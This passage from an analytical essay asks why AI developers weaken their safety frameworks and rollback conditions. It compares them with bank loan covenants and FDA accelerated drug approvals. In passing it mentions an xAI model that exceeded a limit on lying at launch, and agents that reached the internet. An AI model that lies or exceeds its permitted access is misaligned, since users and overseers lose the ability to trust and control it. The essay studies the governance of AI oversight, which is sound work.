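Vaughan also described structural secrecy, in which dividing work between offices keeps people from seeing the whole problem, although nobody intends to hide it. OpenAI had a similar failure in May 2026, when one team had information about agents reaching the internet that didn't get to the leaders who later needed it. These mechanisms would lead us to expect sincere people to reinterpret the conditions gradually, with few revisions for outsiders to find.

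In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal rules because outsiders expect them to, and then keep those rules separate from their daily work, a practice known as decoupling. They avoid close inspection because it would expose the gap. An organisation like this has no need to revise a strict condition, because the condition doesn't affect what it does.

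| Mechanism | Likely fate of the condition | When | Does a valuable system make it more likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time inconsistency | Openly waived or revised | As the trigger approaches | Yes, if stopping becomes more costly |
| Escalation of commitment | Waived or ignored by the managers who chose the system | After bad results | Not necessarily |
| Normalisation of deviance | Reinterpreted little by little | After repeated problems without a disaster | Indirectly, through pressure to keep going |
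| Decoupling | Left in place but not followed | From the beginning | Only if the value depends on outside approval |

The many revisions of AI safety frameworks count against decoupling as a full explanation. A company that ignored its framework would have little reason to weaken it, at least before a law made it enforceable. Anthropic also hired staff and built safeguards to meet its ASL-3 standard. Decoupling may describe some individual promises better than whole frameworks.

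### Loans whose terms change

Bank loans are a useful comparison because their conditions, called covenants, are precise and researchers can study thousands of them. A covenant might set a maximum ratio of debt to earnings, for example. If the borrower breaches it, the lender may cancel the loan and demand its money back.

In *Renegotiation of financial contracts*, Roberts and Sufi (2009) followed 1,000 loan agreements that US companies signed between 1996 and 2005. Borrowers and lenders changed the amount, interest rate or end date of 645. Another 208 ran to their end unchanged, and the rest dropped out of the data or were still running. Excluding these, the parties renegotiated about 75% of the loans, and over 90% of those meant to last more than a year.

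Fewer than 18% of the renegotiations were connected to a covenant breach or a missed payment. Most followed other news, such as an improvement in the borrower's finances or cheaper credit elsewhere. Borrowers who were doing well could often get more money or a lower interest rate because they could threaten to switch lenders. So success brought easier terms, but usually when no condition was about to be triggered.

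Roberts and Sufi's study is limited because they recorded only the first renegotiation of each loan and left out those that changed only covenants, the part of a loan most like a rollback condition. Their loans were also fairly large. Roberts later found, in *The Role of Dynamic Renegotiation and Asymmetric Information in Financial Contracting*, that the parties renegotiate a typical bank loan five times, about every nine months, and significantly change its covenants.

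Changes are also common in more recent data. In *Debt flexibility*, Bidder, Crouzet and colleagues (2026) examined 391,000 loans by large US banks between 2012 and 2023 and found that the interest rate or end date changed in 42% of them. The share was over half for loans from a group of lenders and 37% for loans from a single bank. Group loans are usually much larger, and about half of the difference arises because a large loan justifies the fixed cost of watching the borrower closely. Similarly, an AI company may revise the rules for its most valuable system more often simply because more of its staff are studying them.

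When borrowers breach covenants, lenders are lenient. In *Lender Forbearance*, Bird, Ertan and colleagues (2022) compared borrowers just within and just beyond their covenant limits and estimated that lenders enforce about 11% of breaches, usually through fees or new terms. The rate varied between 5% and 18% over the years. They stress that the exact figure is uncertain because they had to calculate many breaches from company accounts. They also found that lenders enforced less often against borrowers who could easily get money elsewhere, which is close to what the argument from value predicts.

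The consequences of a breach may also depend on whether the lender needs its money back. *The Loan Covenant Channel* (Chodorow-Reich and Falato, 2022) found that about a third of the loans in its sample breached a covenant during the financial crisis of 2008–2009, and that lenders in worse financial health were more likely to respond by cutting the loan.

A borrower can't rewrite a covenant without the lender's consent, so the argument's second premise doesn't hold for loans. Even so, lenders excuse most breaches. Giving the decision to someone else may therefore achieve little if that person also profits from continuing the arrangement. A regulator would have less reason to be lenient than a lender, who earns interest and wants to keep good customers.

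### Drugs that stay on sale

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug for a serious disease on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, if the manufacturer then runs a confirmatory trial to test whether patients really benefit. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw this accelerated approval. The manufacturer sells the drug in the meantime, so it has revenue to lose by the time the result arrives.

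*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), counts 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021. By May 2022, 104 still had unfinished trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original deadline. Four were between five and nearly twelve years late. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent over $18 billion on the 18 drugs involved between 2018 and 2021, an average of about $250 million per drug per year.

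Manufacturers of those drugs had little financial reason to rush trials that might end their sales. But trials also run late because patients are hard to recruit, and the spending figure doesn't show which explanation accounts for the delays. To test whether high sales delay trials, a researcher would have to compare sales of the late drugs with those of similar drugs whose trials were on time.

Failed trials are a clearer test because the trigger has occurred. ACRP's *Many Unproven Cancer Drugs Continue to be Recommended for Patients* (2021) describes a study of 18 uses of cancer drugs that had failed to show a benefit in trials after approval. Manufacturers voluntarily withdrew 11, and the FDA revoked one. The other six remained on the drugs' labels over an average of four years.

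Enforcement in 12 of 18 cases is respectable compared with the 11% for loans, but this rate doesn't measure how quickly enforcement happened. The other six cases aren't necessarily mistakes, since doctors can still have reasons to think a drug helps some patients when a trial misses its main goal.

The FDA also sometimes accepts weaker proof than the word "confirmatory" suggests. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* followed 46 uses approved between 2013 and 2017. Only 20 showed a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials, but the FDA gave 29 regular approval, so at least nine received it without showing that benefit. Many of the regular approvals were based on progression-free survival, the time before a cancer gets worse, which doesn't always mean that patients live longer or better. If the original condition was proof of a longer or better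 life, the FDA seems to have reinterpreted it.

Requiring the measurement to start early may help. Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, traced 167 uses of cancer drugs, of which manufacturers or the FDA had withdrawn 31 by August 2024. The median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years if the confirmatory trial was under way at approval and 7.3 years if it was not. The groups were small and may have differed in other ways, but a company can hardly act on a trial's result before the trial has produced one. According to RAPS, a society for professionals in drug regulation, Congress has given the FDA more power to ensure that trials are under way before approval, and manufacturers must report progress every six months.

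This case is a better comparison than the loans because the FDA earns nothing from a drug's sales. The FDA still has to consider patients, some of whom have no other treatment. The delays also show how much power the manufacturer keeps by running the trial. An AI developer that designs and schedules its own tests has similar power, even if an outsider judges the results.

### Learning, rivals and costly enforcement

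Critics of the argument from value can reply that organisations revise conditions because they learn. If a developer now knows that a threshold it wrote in 2023 catches harmless models, revising the threshold is better than following it.

Developers weakened 75% of the existing commitments that they materially changed. It would be unfair to compare this with an even split between tightening and loosening, because managers who honestly correct every mistake they notice will loosen rules more often than they tighten them. Managers notice an overly strict rule as soon as it stops harmless work, but an overly loose one may cause no trouble until an accident.

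Loan conditions seem to have loosened in a similar way. In *Losing Control?*, Griffin, Nini and Smith (2023) found that the share of US public companies reporting a covenant breach fell by about 70% between 1997 and 2019, as lenders used fewer covenants and set looser limits. Most of the decline came from healthy borrowers, whose breach rate fell from over 5% to under 0.5%. More than half of the breaches they studied led to no important change in the loan.

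However, the looser limits caught only about half of the borrowers in real trouble, down from more than 70%. Lenders typically recovered 7 to 11 percentage points less from companies that went bankrupt without an earlier breach. Griffin and colleagues attribute most of the shift to a change in the kinds of companies that borrow and part of it to optimism among investors. Revising a condition to reduce false alarms can therefore be reasonable even if it also removes some real alarms.

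Competition is another possible cause. Anthropic gave its rivals' behaviour as a main reason for dropping its pause commitment, and a company might give that reason whether or not its own product was making money. Competition and a deployment's value overlap as causes, since a company loses more revenue by stopping if customers can switch to another model. But a company that loosened its conditions because of rivals should restore them once competitors adopt equally strict ones, while one that did so to protect its revenue should keep the looser text. Competitors have not yet agreed on strict conditions, so nobody has been able to make this comparison.

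Organisations also sometimes enforce their conditions even when they lose a lot by doing so. OpenAI delayed Astra and held back its largest training run, although it carried out only part of the halt it had promised. Cancer drugs offer more cases. Tibau and colleagues counted 31 withdrawals, 24 of them in about the last five years, when the programme was much criticised. These cases are consistent with the argument from value, which claims only a tendency. In the invented example, the company stops if the suspension is short or if it expects enough harm from continuing. But a theory that explains both stopping and continuing needs independent estimates of the losses from each, or it will fit any outcome.

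### What the AI cases can show about cause

Anthropic removed a security requirement months before it announced that it had met the redefined AI research threshold, and xAI deleted its limit on lying after a model had exceeded it. Pressure to keep a valuable deployment would produce this order of events, but so would learning and competition, so the order alone doesn't establish why the companies loosened their conditions.

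The timing of a revision can't show which of these causes led to it, because they all grew together. Between 2023 and 2026 the leading developers gained customers, their models became more capable and their rivals improved. A company that revised a condition late in that period was almost certainly more valuable than when it wrote the condition, whatever its reason for the change.

Most of the revised conditions also concerned models that were not yet on sale. These models had no revenue to protect, so their "value" has to mean what the company hoped to earn from them. xAI's coding model, for example, broke the limit at launch, before anyone could depend on it. Expected revenue may influence a decision as strongly as actual revenue, but outsiders can't observe it.

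The best evidence that value affected a decision comes from government. When the White House budget office considered extensions for federal agencies in 2024, it openly took into account the interruption to critical services if a system went offline. Some AI developers gave weight to continuity in writing before any trigger occurred. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, favoured whichever adequate safeguard would change customers' experience least. This shows that the company considered disruption when it wrote its conditions, but not that concern about disruption led it to rewrite them later. To establish that, outsiders would need internal records, such as managers' estimates of what a halt would cost.
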